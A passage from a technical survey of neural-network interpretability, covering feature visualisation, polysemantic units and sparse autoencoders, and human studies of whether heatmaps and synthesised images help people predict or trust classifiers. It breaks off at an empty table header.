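They also object to the common practice of looking at the photographs that activate a unit most. The photographs selected by a cut-off tend to barely pass it, and a slightly different cut-off can change the selection. The search is also limited to the photographs in the collection.

Zhou and colleagues extracted features from DINOv3, a large vision model, and chose 100 at random. They adjusted each method to reach a similar activation and asked four people to rate, from 1 to 4, how clearly each set of four images showed a shared concept. The average rating was 2.92 for their method, 1.92 for MACO and 1.95 for DiffExplainer. This is good evidence that their images are easier to interpret, but the raters couldn't know whether the concept they saw was the one that activated the feature. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a prior based on natural images can hide unnatural patterns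 that matter to the network. Their method is also slower than ordinary activation maximisation and needs more memory.

### Searching for text

Language models take discrete tokens as input, so activation maximisation cannot follow a gradient in small steps from "cat" to "dog". Trying every text is also impossible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ different texts of ten tokens.

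One way to use gradient ascent on text is to let the search mix tokens, because the proportions of a mixture can change gradually. The network represents each token as a list of numbers, its embedding, so an input can be 50% "cat" and 50% "dog", with an embedding halfway between the two. But the best mixture may not correspond to any text. Suppose each embedding is a single number e, with −1 for "cat" and 1 for "dog", and a unit computes 1 − |e|. The even mixture has an embedding of 0 and gives the unit's maximum of 1, while either word alone gives 0.

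DEXTER uses Gumbel-softmax to avoid feeding mixtures of tokens to the model. It adds random noise to the tokens' scores and picks the token with the highest result, so the model always receives real words. For the backward pass, it replaces this choice with a smooth approximation that has a gradient. Carnemolla and colleagues use this to find words that activate an image classifier, but the same approach can in principle target a unit in a language model. The search would still need a prior to keep the text readable. A language model can supply one because it assigns a probability to every text, and log p(x) then serves the same purpose as it does for images.

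## Whether synthesised images show how the network works

Users of activation maximisation mostly want to know how the network processes ordinary photographs. A high-scoring synthesised image may not show this, because the network may compute an equally high score for a photograph in a different way.

### Comparing the paths

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, devised a check for this, much as earlier researchers had devised randomisation tests for heatmaps. If a synthesised cat shows how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same hidden units as photographs of cats do. They studied the class logits of Inception-V1, an ImageNet classifier, because there is no doubt about what a class logit ought to respond to. For each of ten randomly chosen classes, they made ten images with the 2017 method from *Feature Visualization*. At every layer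 they then calculated Spearman's rank correlation between the activations for pairs of images, and rescaled the averages:

similarity = (r_synth − r_diff) / (r_same − r_diff)

r_synth is the correlation between synthesised images and photographs of their own class, r_same is the correlation between photographs of the same class, and r_diff is the correlation between photographs of different classes. If these were 0.32, 0.50 and 0.30, the similarity would be 0.1. A similarity of 1 means that a synthesised cat resembles cat photographs as much as they resemble each other, while 0 means that it resembles them no more than a photograph from another class, such as pizza, does.

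The similarity stayed close to 0 through about the first two thirds of the layers. It rose only in the last third, where some rise is expected because the search maximises the logit at the end of the network. Two other similarity measures gave the same result. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the network processes the two kinds of input along largely different paths, so these images don't explain how it processes photographs.

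Geirhos and colleagues accept that low similarity is unsurprising in the early layers, which detect edges and colours, because even a good drawing of a cat differs from a photograph in these. But the similarity was also low in layers that researchers describe as detecting parts of objects. To check whether any unfamiliar image would produce the same result, they used NINCO, a collection of photographs of things that belong to no ImageNet class. In all but the last few layers, NINCO photographs of the same kind of thing were much more similar to one another than the synthesised images were to ImageNet photographs. Ordinary unfamiliarity therefore can't explain the result, although synthesised images may be much stranger than anything in NINCO.

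The check covered one network and one way of making the images. A plot by Görgün and colleagues suggests a similar result for ResNet-50. They compared activations in the second-to-last layer for five dog breeds. The images made with the 2017 method all fell in a single spot, away from every photograph, while images from their own method, VITAL, fell in the middle of the correct breed's cluster. But VITAL searches for images whose activations match those of photographs, so its good result here is partly due to its design.

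Even an image that passes the check can misrepresent what a unit detects. Suppose every cow in the training data stands on grass, and a unit detects only the grass. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a realistic image of a cow on grass would pass but still suggest that the unit detects cows. Someone who controls a model can also make its synthesised images misleading while barely changing how it classifies photographs.

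### What a maximum reveals about the rest of a function

Better images might pass the check, but Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit that applies to perfect ones. Let f be a unit's activation, and suppose that a user knows the inputs with the lowest and highest activation, x_min and x_max, and the activations themselves, f_min and f_max. The user wants to predict f at a new input. Guessing the midpoint between f_min and f_max can never be wrong by more than

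(f_max − f_min) / 2.

The theorem is that no rule can guarantee a smaller error, even if the user knows that f is a neural network. For any rule and any network, there is another network with the same four values on which the rule's largest error is at least this big.

Two functions of a single input between 0 and 1 show why:

f₁(x) = ReLU(2x − 1)

f₂(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − 2x)

The second function, f₂, is the capped-sum network with x as both inputs. Both functions have their lowest value, 0, at x = 0 and their highest, 1, at x = 1, so a user could receive the same two examples for each. But at x = 0.5, f₁ is 0 and f₂ is 1, so any single prediction there is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. Each function has a flat stretch, so one of its extremes isn't unique, but tilting that stretch slightly would make it unique and hardly change the gap between the functions.

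Neither function ever decreases, so knowing that more of a feature never lowers the activation wouldn't help. Even knowing that a function is linear may not be enough. For two inputs that each range from 0 to 1, x1 and 1 − x2 both have their minimum at (0, 1) and their maximum at (1, 0), but at (1, 1) the first is 1 and the second is 0. The guarantee holds for constant functions and for linear functions of one input. A user who knows that the slope can't exceed a small enough limit can also tell whether a new input's activation is nearer the top or the bottom of the range.

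Image priors can add some information. With a size penalty, for example, the search would return (0, 0) for the function 1 − x2 and a point with a positive x1 for the function x1, so the two functions can be distinguished. Showing more maxima is of limited help, because two simple functions can share their ten highest points and still differ at nearby points.

Like the impossibility theorem for attribution, this is a worst-case result. Geirhos and colleagues argue that training could easily produce functions as simple as their counterexamples, but they leave open how often it does. They also looked for signs that simpler units are easier to interpret. Among 84 units of Inception-V1, people understood a unit better if the gradient changed direction less in the first steps of the search, with a rank correlation of −0.36. Another measure of the search path's straightness had almost no correlation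 with understanding (0.02), so they call the evidence very preliminary.

### One maximum, many kinds of input

The logit for "grocery store" must respond to both rows of fruit and shop fronts. Suppose x1 measures fruit, x2 measures shop fronts, and the logit is the larger of the two. A search that starts at (0.2, 0.1) raises only x1, because the logit's slope with respect to x2 is zero there, so the user never learns that the logit also responds to shop fronts. If the logit is x1 + x2 instead, the search raises both and produces an image that mixes them in a way that may not occur in any photograph.

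Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, dealt with this by choosing where the search starts:

1. Run the roughly 1,300 training photographs of a class through the network and record the 4,096 activations of a late layer for each.
2. Place the photographs on a two-dimensional map that keeps similar ones close together, and divide them into ten clusters.
3. Average the 15 photographs nearest the centre of each cluster.
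4. Start one search from each average.

For "grocery store", the searches produced rows of differently coloured produce, a scene with a cashier and the outside of a shop. For "bell pepper", they produced separate red, yellow and green peppers, where a single search might blend the colours. Hidden units also had several facets, which were hardly distinguishable in the first two layers but became increasingly diverse from the third layer on.

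A researcher has to choose the number of clusters, and the starting point doesn't always determine where the search ends. A search that started from an image of a stuffed pepper produced a whole pepper. The network may ignore the stuffing, or whole peppers may be so common in the training data that the search drifts towards them. Searches for one hidden unit started from a photocopier and a truck, and both ended at a yellow dog. If a facet doesn't appear in the synthesised images, that is therefore only weak evidence that the unit doesn't respond to it.

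### Units that respond to unrelated things

Nguyen and colleagues visualised a hidden unit that seemed to combine a turtle with a scuba diver. Because the 15 photographs that activated it most also included whales and sharks, they suggested that it detects "something underwater". They couldn't establish whether the unit represents that general idea or mixes several specific ones, and neither deconvolution nor LRP settled the question.

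Other units have no apparent theme. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a unit in the large vision model DINOv2 that responds to dogs, violins and oceans. Researchers call such units polysemantic. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than a layer has units, so the concepts have to share units. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hesse, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) points out that feature visualisation was not designed to show several concepts at once.

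A popular remedy is to aim the search at a different target. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to describe a layer's activations a as a sum of a few features. In its basic form, training minimises

‖a − Dz‖² + λ Σₖ |zₖ|

where the autoencoder computes the feature values z from a, each column of D is the pattern of activations that belongs to one feature, and λ sets how strongly the training favours descriptions with few active features.

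Suppose a layer has three units. Dogs produce the activations (1, 1, 0), violins (0, 1, 1) and oceans (1, 0, 1). Each unit responds to two unrelated things, so a search that maximises the second unit may produce an image of a dog, a violin or a blend of the two. An autoencoder with one feature for each pattern can describe a dog with one nonzero number, whereas describing it by the units takes two. If each feature vector has length 1, the penalty is 1.41λ when using the dog feature and 2λ when using the units, so training favours the dog feature. The search can then maximise that feature alone. Flovik used this method to obtain the golf-ball image described earlier.

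However, the description is only approximate. Bağcı and colleagues compared several autoencoders on DINOv2, each with eight times as many features as the layer has units. They measured accuracy after replacing the original activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions. The coherence score below measures how similar the top images for a unit or feature are to one another in the model's own representation.

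| Target of the explanation | Coherence of top images | Variance of activations reproduced | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | 36.2 | 100% | 84.3% |
| Basic sparse autoencoder | 19.3 | 47.8% | 77.6% |
| JumpReLU autoencoder | 22.6 | 99.97% | 84.3% |
| Matching Pursuit autoencoder | 56.9 | 90.3% | 82.9% |
| DUNE | 64.9 | 100% | 84.3% |

Two of these autoencoders had less coherent features than the original units, so using an autoencoder does not guarantee clearer targets. The Matching Pursuit version had much more coherent features but lost about a tenth of the variance, so an image made for one of its features explains an approximation of the network. Learned features can also change from one training run to the next.

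DUNE, the method of Bağcı and colleagues, avoids the approximation by splitting each unit exactly. It takes the image regions that activate the unit most, calculates how much each unit in the previous layer contributed to the activation, and groups the regions by these contributions. It then divides the unit's weights among the groups. For example, if a unit computes 2q₁ + 2q₂, and dogs activate q₁ while violins activate q₂, the new subunits are 2q₁ and 2q₂. Their sum equals the original unit for every input. In repeated runs, the subunits were 92% similar, compared with 87% for the features of an autoencoder designed for stability. Because DUNE splits each unit separately, several subunits in a layer may represent the same concept. So far, it works only on linear layers and the simplest convolutions.

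### Photographs as an alternative

The simplest way to study a unit or feature is to look at the photographs that activate it most. They show more variety than a single synthesised image, and *Feature Visualization* notes that one can also look at photographs with moderate or weak activations, whereas a search usually returns one extreme. They pass the path check because they are photographs. But they also contain whatever else was in front of the camera. If all the top photographs show cows on grass, a user can't tell whether the unit detects cows or grass. A search with a weak prior is better in this respect because it mostly adds things that raise the activation.

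An example shows the size of the cut-off bias that Zhou and colleagues object to. Suppose a unit's activations follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a researcher collects the photographs that score above 3. About 83% of these photographs score below 3.5, and raising the cut-off to 3.1 removes 28% of them. If the researcher instead uses Zhou and colleagues' method, which weights every photograph by exp(β·s), where s is its activation, and sets β to give the same average activation of 3.28, only 32% of the weight above 3 lies below 3.5, but 39% of the total weight falls on photographs that score below 3.

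Weighting a small collection too strongly creates the opposite bias. With four photographs that score 5, 4, 4 and 3, the highest-scoring one gets 53% of the weight at β = 1 and 99% at β = 5. The explanation then depends almost entirely on one extreme example, which may not be typical of what activates the unit.

As the last section described, optimised images can be unlike any typical photograph, and their appearance partly reflects the prior. A feature's activation also does little to determine what the image shows. When Zhou and colleagues also rewarded their generated images for matching a text prompt, the content changed greatly while the feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7.

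In the DINOv3 test, the features came from a transcoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder. Two language models rated the images alongside the four people. GPT-5.4 gave the new sampling method's images an average of 2.90 out of 4, compared with 2.09 for MACO and 2.14 for DiffExplainer, and Gemini also ranked the new method first. The raters' written descriptions agreed slightly more for its images than for the others. But the raters saw only generated images, so we can't tell from the study whether generated images are clearer than the top-activating photographs, which take far less computation to find.

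### Hypotheses and tests

Synthesised images are best defended as a source of hypotheses, which researchers can then test by other means. *Feature Visualization* presents them as one tool among several. Geirhos and colleagues recommend them for exploring a network but not for confirming a claim about it, and advise always combining them with other methods, including real photographs.

Flovik's work shows what such a test can look like. After visualising the features of a ResNet-18, he suppressed one at a time by shrinking the weights of the final layer:

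w′ᵢⱼ = wᵢⱼ · max(0, 1 − α|cⱼ|)

Here wᵢⱼ connects activation j to class i, cⱼ is the feature's share in activation j, and α sets the strength of the edit. Suppressing the main feature for "church" reduced accuracy on churches to almost zero and had little effect on other classes. This confirmed that the network relies on the feature to recognise churches.

Bağcı and colleagues ran a similar test on LLaVA-OneVision, a model that describes images in words. They asked it whether a picture contained an object, such as a cake, and suppressed the subunits that contributed most to a "yes". When suppressing DUNE's subunits removed the object from the caption, the caption generally kept more of the other objects than it did after edits to the original units or to autoencoder features.

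Suppressing a feature can also show that a class depends on it less than the feature's most activating photographs suggest. For another of Flovik's features, those photographs showed churches and old, column-shaped petrol pumps, so he called it the tower feature. Suppressing it lowered the accuracy on petrol pumps but left churches largely unaffected, probably because the network can also recognise a church by its stained glass or steeple. This result doesn't prove that "tower" is the right name, since the feature might respond to some other property that these pumps and churches share. Testing that would require changing the shape in the photographs and measuring the feature's activation again.

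## Whether the explanations help people

People can learn nothing from an explanation even when it is faithful to the network. To test whether explanations help, researchers give people a task, such as predicting a classifier's answers, and compare the performance of those who see explanations with that of those who don't. Asking people how convincing they find an explanation is quicker, but their ratings may be only weakly related to how well they perform the task.

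### The copyright tag

Heatmaps had a well-known success with PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs used to compare image classifiers. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) trained two classifiers on it, a deep network and an older type that summarises local patterns in an image. Both recognised horses very accurately. LRP heatmaps for the deep network highlighted the horse and its rider, but those for the older classifier mostly highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming their source. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the organisers and participants of the PASCAL VOC challenge had overlooked these tags for years.

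Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the photographs to test whether the tag mattered, as the heatmaps had suggested. Cutting out the tag greatly lowered the older classifier's score for "horse" but hardly changed the deep network's. Pasting a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

The deep network also used a shortcut. Its input had to be square, so the software padded the edges of the photographs. For aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use this as a sign of an aeroplane. Lapuschkin and colleagues missed the shortcut when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes, and noticed it only after a program called SpRAy had grouped similar heatmaps. A strip of blue beside a blue sky is harder to recognise as irrelevant than a tag in a corner.

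### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

The tag example shows that heatmaps can expose a shortcut, but not how often they do so for an ordinary user. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this by deliberately building shortcuts into networks. They added a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. In one task, a network estimated bone age from X-rays of hands, and only the X-rays of children before puberty had the tag. They counted a network as relying on the shortcut if adding the artefact to other images changed more than 85% of its predictions to the class that had it in training, and as sound if it changed no more than 10%.

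When an image contained the tag, heatmaps usually highlighted it, both for networks that relied on it and for sound networks that did not. Adebayo and colleagues used SSIM, a similarity score where 1 means identical, to compare each map with an ideal one that highlighted only the tag. For bone age, gradient maps scored 0.65 for the network that relied on the tag and 0.56 for the sound one. For dog breeds, the sound network's maps scored slightly higher, at 0.76 against 0.71. None of the attribution methods reliably detected the blurred background.

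A user who has never thought of tags and doesn't happen to pick a tagged image will see only maps of untagged images. These maps did differ between the two kinds of network, but a user normally has just one network and can't compare it with a sound version. Nothing in the map indicates the tag either, because the tag isn't in the image.

In a separate experiment, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of them had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned one group, but not the other, about possible shortcuts. Participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, the training images with the most influence on a prediction, or results from TCAV, which measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept that the user defines in advance. A control group saw only the predictions. The table gives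 the median ratings.

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Shortcut, no warning | Shortcut, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, heatmaps lowered the median rating of the model with the shortcut from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale. This suggests some doubt, but Adebayo and colleagues point out that it isn't a rejection. A warning didn't change the median ratings of people who saw heatmaps, which stayed at 4 for the sound model and 3 for the model with the shortcut. Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the model with the shortcut.

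*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts after all, but it relies on an automatic score, so it doesn't show that people would notice them. Even an expert who notices a surprising feature can't be sure it is a fault. As Haufe and colleagues point out, the feature may be a suppressor variable, which a good model uses to remove noise. It is therefore safest to use a heatmap to check a specific suspicion about a visible feature, on images that contain it, and then to edit the images as Lapuschkin and colleagues did.

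### Predicting what a classifier will do

Someone who understands a classifier should be able to predict its answers, including the wrong ones. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) used this as a test of understanding in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, with 1,150 participants. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new images. Some also saw heatmaps while studying, but nobody saw them while predicting, because a heatmap could reveal the answer. One control group saw no heatmaps, and another saw maps that marked whatever was visually striking in the image and had nothing to do with the classifier.

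Each of the three tasks had two possible answers. In the first, the classifier distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. In the second, it distinguished two families of plants by their leaves, which most people can't do. In the third, it distinguished kit foxes from red foxes and was wrong on half the images shown. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions in the last test.

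| Shown while studying | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No heatmap | 62.9 | 78.6 | 58.8 |
| Map unrelated to the classifier | 61.4 | 80.2 | 48.5 |
| Gradient | 73.3 | 82.4 | 58.2 |
| Gradient times input | 67.9 | 79.5 | 62.6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 73.2 | 85.3 | 58.3 |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0 | 86.3 | 61.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1 | 82.4 | 54.1 |
| Occlusion | 78.1 | 82.9 | 55.1 |

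Over all three tests, Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad helped significantly with huskies and wolves. The gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients helped significantly with leaves, though the effect was smaller. No method helped with foxes.

Colin and colleagues found that the best predictor of the failure was how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. If a map highlights snow, a person can work out the rule at once, but if it highlights the ears of both kinds of fox, the person still doesn't know whether the classifier responds to their shape, size or colour, because a heatmap shows only where the evidence is. Neither the complexity of the maps nor differences in faithfulness, as measured by a deletion test, explained the failure. If anything, the more faithful methods tended to be slightly less useful. The similarity explanation is plausible, but it rests on only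 three tasks, and the one in which heatmaps failed involved a single pair of classes.

### Convincing and correct

People often need to decide whether to believe a prediction. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports 19 studies of this, with 50 participants each. The studies used photographs of birds and left out the species names, so that people had to rely on the explanations. When people saw one prediction with its Grad-CAM heatmap, they believed 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones. On ImageNet, the figures were 70.8% and 55.2%.

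In another task, people saw heatmaps for four possible species and had to choose the correct one. They succeeded 71.2% of the time when the classifier was right but only 26.4% of the time when it was wrong, about the same as guessing. When asked instead which species the classifier had chosen, they identified its choice in 53.6% of the cases where it was wrong. People could thus learn something from the heatmaps about the classifier's preference but almost nothing about whether to trust it, as one would expect, since the method explains the score of a class without checking whether the class is correct.

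These studies had no group without explanations, because people given neither names nor heatmaps would have had no basis for answering. People often believed wrong predictions that came with heatmaps, but without such a group the studies cannot show that the heatmaps caused the belief. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) also criticises the studies' questions for asking people to rate vague qualities on fine scales, though it is mainly about explanations that compare parts of an image with stored examples.

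Participants still valued the explanations. Kim and colleagues asked them how much more accurate a model without explanations would have to be before they preferred it. The average answer was 6.2 percentage points for low-risk uses, such as identifying birds, and 10.9 for high-risk uses, such as driving. Participants rated their understanding of the explanations at 3.8 out of 5, and lowered this to 3.5 after learning how well they had done. The fact that people find an explanation useful is therefore poor evidence that it improves their decisions.

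In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 people whether a classifier's label for a photograph was right, and included a group without heatmaps. Everyone saw the label and the classifier's confidence, and most people also saw one kind of explanation. Extremal perturbation, one of the two attribution methods, searches for a small region that keeps the class score as high as possible. For comparison, one group saw a map of the most eye-catching object, made without the classifier, and another saw the three most similar training photographs with the same label. A third of the test images had correct labels, a third had wrong ones, and a third had been altered slightly to mislead the classifier. The table gives the average percentage of correct decisions.

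| Shown besides the confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Map made without the classifier | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Similar training photographs | 76.1 | 57.2 |

On ImageNet, the heatmaps made little difference, and the three kinds did not differ significantly. Similar photographs helped more, perhaps because people could easily see when they didn't match the image being classified. In a small test with 11 machine-learning researchers, those who saw similar photographs were also more accurate than those who saw Grad-CAM (76.7% against 68.0%). On dog breeds, both extremal perturbation and similar photographs made people significantly less accurate. Two breeds can look almost identical to a non-expert, so the explanations seemed to support a wrong label.

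### Displayed confidence

The same experiment gives some evidence about uncertainty estimates. Nguyen and colleagues compared people's decisions with those of a simple rule that accepts a label whenever the softmax confidence reaches a threshold. They weighted the results for unaltered images to match how often each type of image occurs in the original collections. On ImageNet, the rule was right 80.8% of the time, and people who saw the confidence were right 84.8% of the time. On dog breeds, the rule was right 81.1% of the time, and people who saw the confidence did worse, with or without a heatmap.

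The best thresholds were 0.55 for ImageNet and 0.50 for dogs. This makes sense if the confidence is roughly calibrated, because a label with a confidence above 0.5 is then more likely to be right than wrong. Someone who knows nothing about dog breeds will do worse by overruling the threshold. On ImageNet, which contains many everyday objects, people could also use their own knowledge.

However, everyone in the experiment saw the model's confidence, so the experiment can't show how people would have decided without it. Nguyen and colleagues also cite earlier studies of tasks without images. In one, displayed confidence increased people's trust. In another, by Bansal and colleagues (2020), it helped people and a model make more accurate decisions together on language tasks. Explanations in that study made people more likely to accept the model's answer whether or not it was correct.

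People can make more correct decisions by accepting more of a classifier's answers, even if they get no better at spotting its mistakes. Suppose a classifier is right on 80 of 100 images, and people accept 80% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. They accept 64 right answers and reject 10 wrong ones, which makes 74 correct decisions. If a display leads them to accept 90% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones, they make 72 + 8 = 80. But if only 50 of the 100 answers are right, they make 65 correct decisions with or without the display. Researchers therefore have to report how people respond to right and wrong answers separately.

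This may explain part of another result on ImageNet. Under the weighting in which most labels are correct, heatmaps raised accuracy from 84.8% to as much as 88.8%, although they made little difference on the test images in the table. People who saw Grad-CAM or extremal perturbation did tend to accept more labels. But the map made without the classifier also helped, even though people who saw it tended to reject more labels. Their gain in accuracy can't have come from learning how the classifier worked.

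For altered photographs of dogs, showing only the model's confidence worked best, because explanations tended to make people agree with the wrong label. In all of these results, the confidence was a single softmax probability. The experiments don't test whether people decide better when they see an ensemble's disagreement, or separate scores for aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

### Predicting what a unit responds to

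The natural test of activation maximisation is whether its images help people predict a unit's response to a new photograph. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, showed people two photographs and asked which one activated a unit of Inception-V1 more strongly. As help, participants saw either images made with the 2017 method from *Feature Visualization* or photographs from ImageNet. Both sets included images that activated the unit very strongly and images that activated it very weakly.

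In the first experiment, with ten participants, accuracy was 82% with synthesised images and 92% with photographs. Without any examples it was close to 50%, the level of guessing. People were also more confident with photographs and answered about 3.7 seconds faster. In a second experiment, with 23 participants, experts and lay people did not differ significantly, and photographs remained better when people saw only one example (73% against 65%). Synthesised images therefore contain useful information, but less than photographs, which are much easier to obtain.

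Supporters of synthesised images could reply that this task doesn't test the images' main advantage, which is separating features that occur together in photographs, such as a dog's eyes and the rest of its face. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this with 323 crowdworkers in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). They made two copies of a photograph, covered a different area of each with a square, and asked the workers which copy activated the unit more strongly.

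People were right 60% of the time without examples, 67% with synthesised images and 66–67% with photographs or other alternatives. One alternative, which blurred everything in each photograph except the most important patch, was no better. Two of the researchers who took the test did only slightly better than the crowdworkers. Choosing the copy in which the main object was still visible was right 63% of the time. A larger square could cover several features at once, so the test can't detect a very precise understanding, but it provides no evidence that synthesised images are better at isolating causes.

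Newer networks haven't changed this result. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the first task for 767 units in nine networks and collected more than 130,000 responses. The networks ranged from 6.8 million to 89 million parameters, and some were trained on 400 million images rather than about one million. With photographs as examples, people scored about 80% for all of them, and none was easier to understand than the oldest. Photographs helped people more than synthesised images did for every network tested with both. Training a network to resist small adversarial changes made its synthesised images more helpful, but photographs still helped more.

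They also made the task slightly harder for two of the networks by having people compare photographs from near the top and bottom of the activation range, such as the 99th percentile, instead of those with the most extreme activations. Accuracy fell sharply when the examples were photographs, and almost to the level of guessing when they were synthesised images. This fits the theorem of Geirhos and colleagues that one can infer little about a function's other values from its extremes. The high scores in the easier version therefore exaggerate how well people understand a unit, because most photographs don't produce extreme activations.

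More recent methods make much clearer images, but the newer human studies have measured different things. In 2025, Carnemolla and colleagues asked 100 crowdworkers to compare generated images with regions that heatmaps had highlighted in real photographs. People more often saw a similarity in meaning with images from DEXTER, and a similarity in shape, texture or colour with those from the older DiffExplainer. They were also more likely to see some similarity with DEXTER's images. Neither this study nor Zhou and colleagues' 2026 ratings study asked people to predict a network's response to a new photograph, so neither shows whether the newer images would do better than photographs in Borowski and colleagues' test.

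## Using the three methods together

The output of one method can also serve as the input to another, although the combination has the faults of both. An attribution method can explain an uncertainty score, a set of networks can show how far a heatmap depends on the network that produced it, and example images can show what the units behind a prediction respond to.

### Attributing uncertainty

Attribution can be applied to an uncertainty score instead of the class logit. The user supplies an input and usually several networks, and the method returns a score for each feature's share of the uncertainty.

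The capped-sum network and the plain sum x1 + x2 can be treated as a two-member ensemble. Where the inputs sum to s > 1, the variance between the members is (s − 1)²/4, which is 0.25 at (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients attributes 0.125 of this variance to each input. The gradient gives each input 0.5, the rate at which the variance grows as that input increases.

For entropy, the gradient can vanish where users need it most. Two classes have the highest possible entropy when each has a probability of 0.5, and a smooth curve is flat at its peak, so the most uncertain inputs get a gradient of zero. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient-based Uncertainty Attribution for Explainable Bayesian Deep Learning*, avoid vanishing gradients by passing the uncertainty back in three steps:

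1. Divide the total entropy among the classes. Class i gets its own term in the formula, −p̄ᵢ log p̄ᵢ.
2. Pass each class's share on to the logits of every network in the ensemble, mostly to the logit of the same class.
3. Make a heatmap for each logit, rescale it to sum to 1, multiply it by the logit's share and combine the results.

If cat and dog each have a probability of 0.5, each class gets 0.5 bits. The areas that matter for "cat" receive about half of the uncertainty, and those that matter for "dog" receive the other half. The pixel scores add up to the entropy only because step 3 rescales them, so completeness is not evidence here that the map is accurate. The scores also can't be negative, so the map can't show that a sharp part of the photograph reduced the uncertainty.

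*Visualizing Uncertainty* (Jeong, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) presents separate gradient-based maps for missing evidence and conflicting evidence, which need different remedies. But the maps are computed from the output of an evidential network, and training labels don't determine how much evidence such a network should predict.

Shapley values do allow negative scores. In InfoSHAP, which Watson and colleagues proposed in 2023, the value of a set of features S is an average entropy. Koenen, Battistin and colleagues (2026), in *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty*, write it as

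v(S) = E[H(Y | x_S, X_rest)]

where Y is the outcome, the features in S keep their values and the others come from the data. A positive score means that a feature makes the prediction more uncertain than the average prediction.

Suppose half of all patients smoke and half, independently, are over 60. A model's predictions are completely uncertain for older smokers (1 bit of entropy) and certain for everyone else, so the average entropy is 0.25 bits. For an older smoker, smoking and age each score 0.375. For a younger smoker, smoking scores 0.125 and age scores −0.375. Smoking gets a positive score even though the prediction for this patient is certain, because smoking raises the uncertainty when age is unknown.

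Koenen and colleagues extend the method to models with several outputs, such as hourly weather forecasts. In a simple example, noon and 1 p.m. are each equally likely to be warm or cool. On half of all days a weather front makes the two hours identical, and on the other days they are independent. Each hour has an entropy of 1 bit with or without the front, so scoring the hours separately gives the front a score of zero. The joint entropy is 1 bit with the front and 2 bits without it, an average of 1.5 bits, so the front's joint score is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5.

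The conformal version applies to numerical predictions, such as house prices, and divides the width of the prediction interval among the features. *Unveil Sources of Uncertainty* (Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and colleagues, 2025) trains a separate model on every subset of the features and records the width of its interval. If the interval is 10 wide with no features, 6 with floor area alone, 8 with location alone and 3 with both, the Shapley values are −4.5 for floor area and −2.5 for location. Together they account for the reduction from 10 to 3.

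These scores describe how useful each feature is to a training procedure, whereas the gradient and entropy versions describe models that already exist. Calculating them for 16 features requires training 65,536 models. In a test with that many features, sampling 1,000 random feature orders made the calculation about ten times faster. Il Idrissi and colleagues used linear and tree-based models, and retraining a deep network this often would rarely be practical. The simplest conformal method gives every input an interval of the same width, so the scores can't explain why one prediction is less certain than another.

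### How well do uncertainty attributions work?

Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, compared attributions of ensemble variance using a method by Bley and colleagues. The program makes a heatmap for each member of the ensemble and calculates how much each feature's score varies. If the scores within each heatmap sum to that member's output, then

Var(output) = Σᵢ Var(Rᵢ) + Σ_{i≠j} Cov(Rᵢ, Rⱼ)

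where Rᵢ is the score of feature i. The uncertainty map uses only the variances. In the two-member ensemble at (1, 1), the capped sum gives each input 0.5 and the plain sum gives each input 1. Each input's variance is 0.0625, so the map accounts for 0.125 of the total variance of 0.25, and the covariances account for the rest. The omission can matter more than this. If one member gives scores of (1, 0) and another (0, 1), both outputs are 1 and their variance is zero, but the map gives each feature 0.25.

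Schiller and colleagues applied eight measures to two data sets, one on wine quality and one of handwritten digits. The table gives four of the results for wine, with the ensemble produced by dropout.

| Measure | LRP | Integrated Gradients | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
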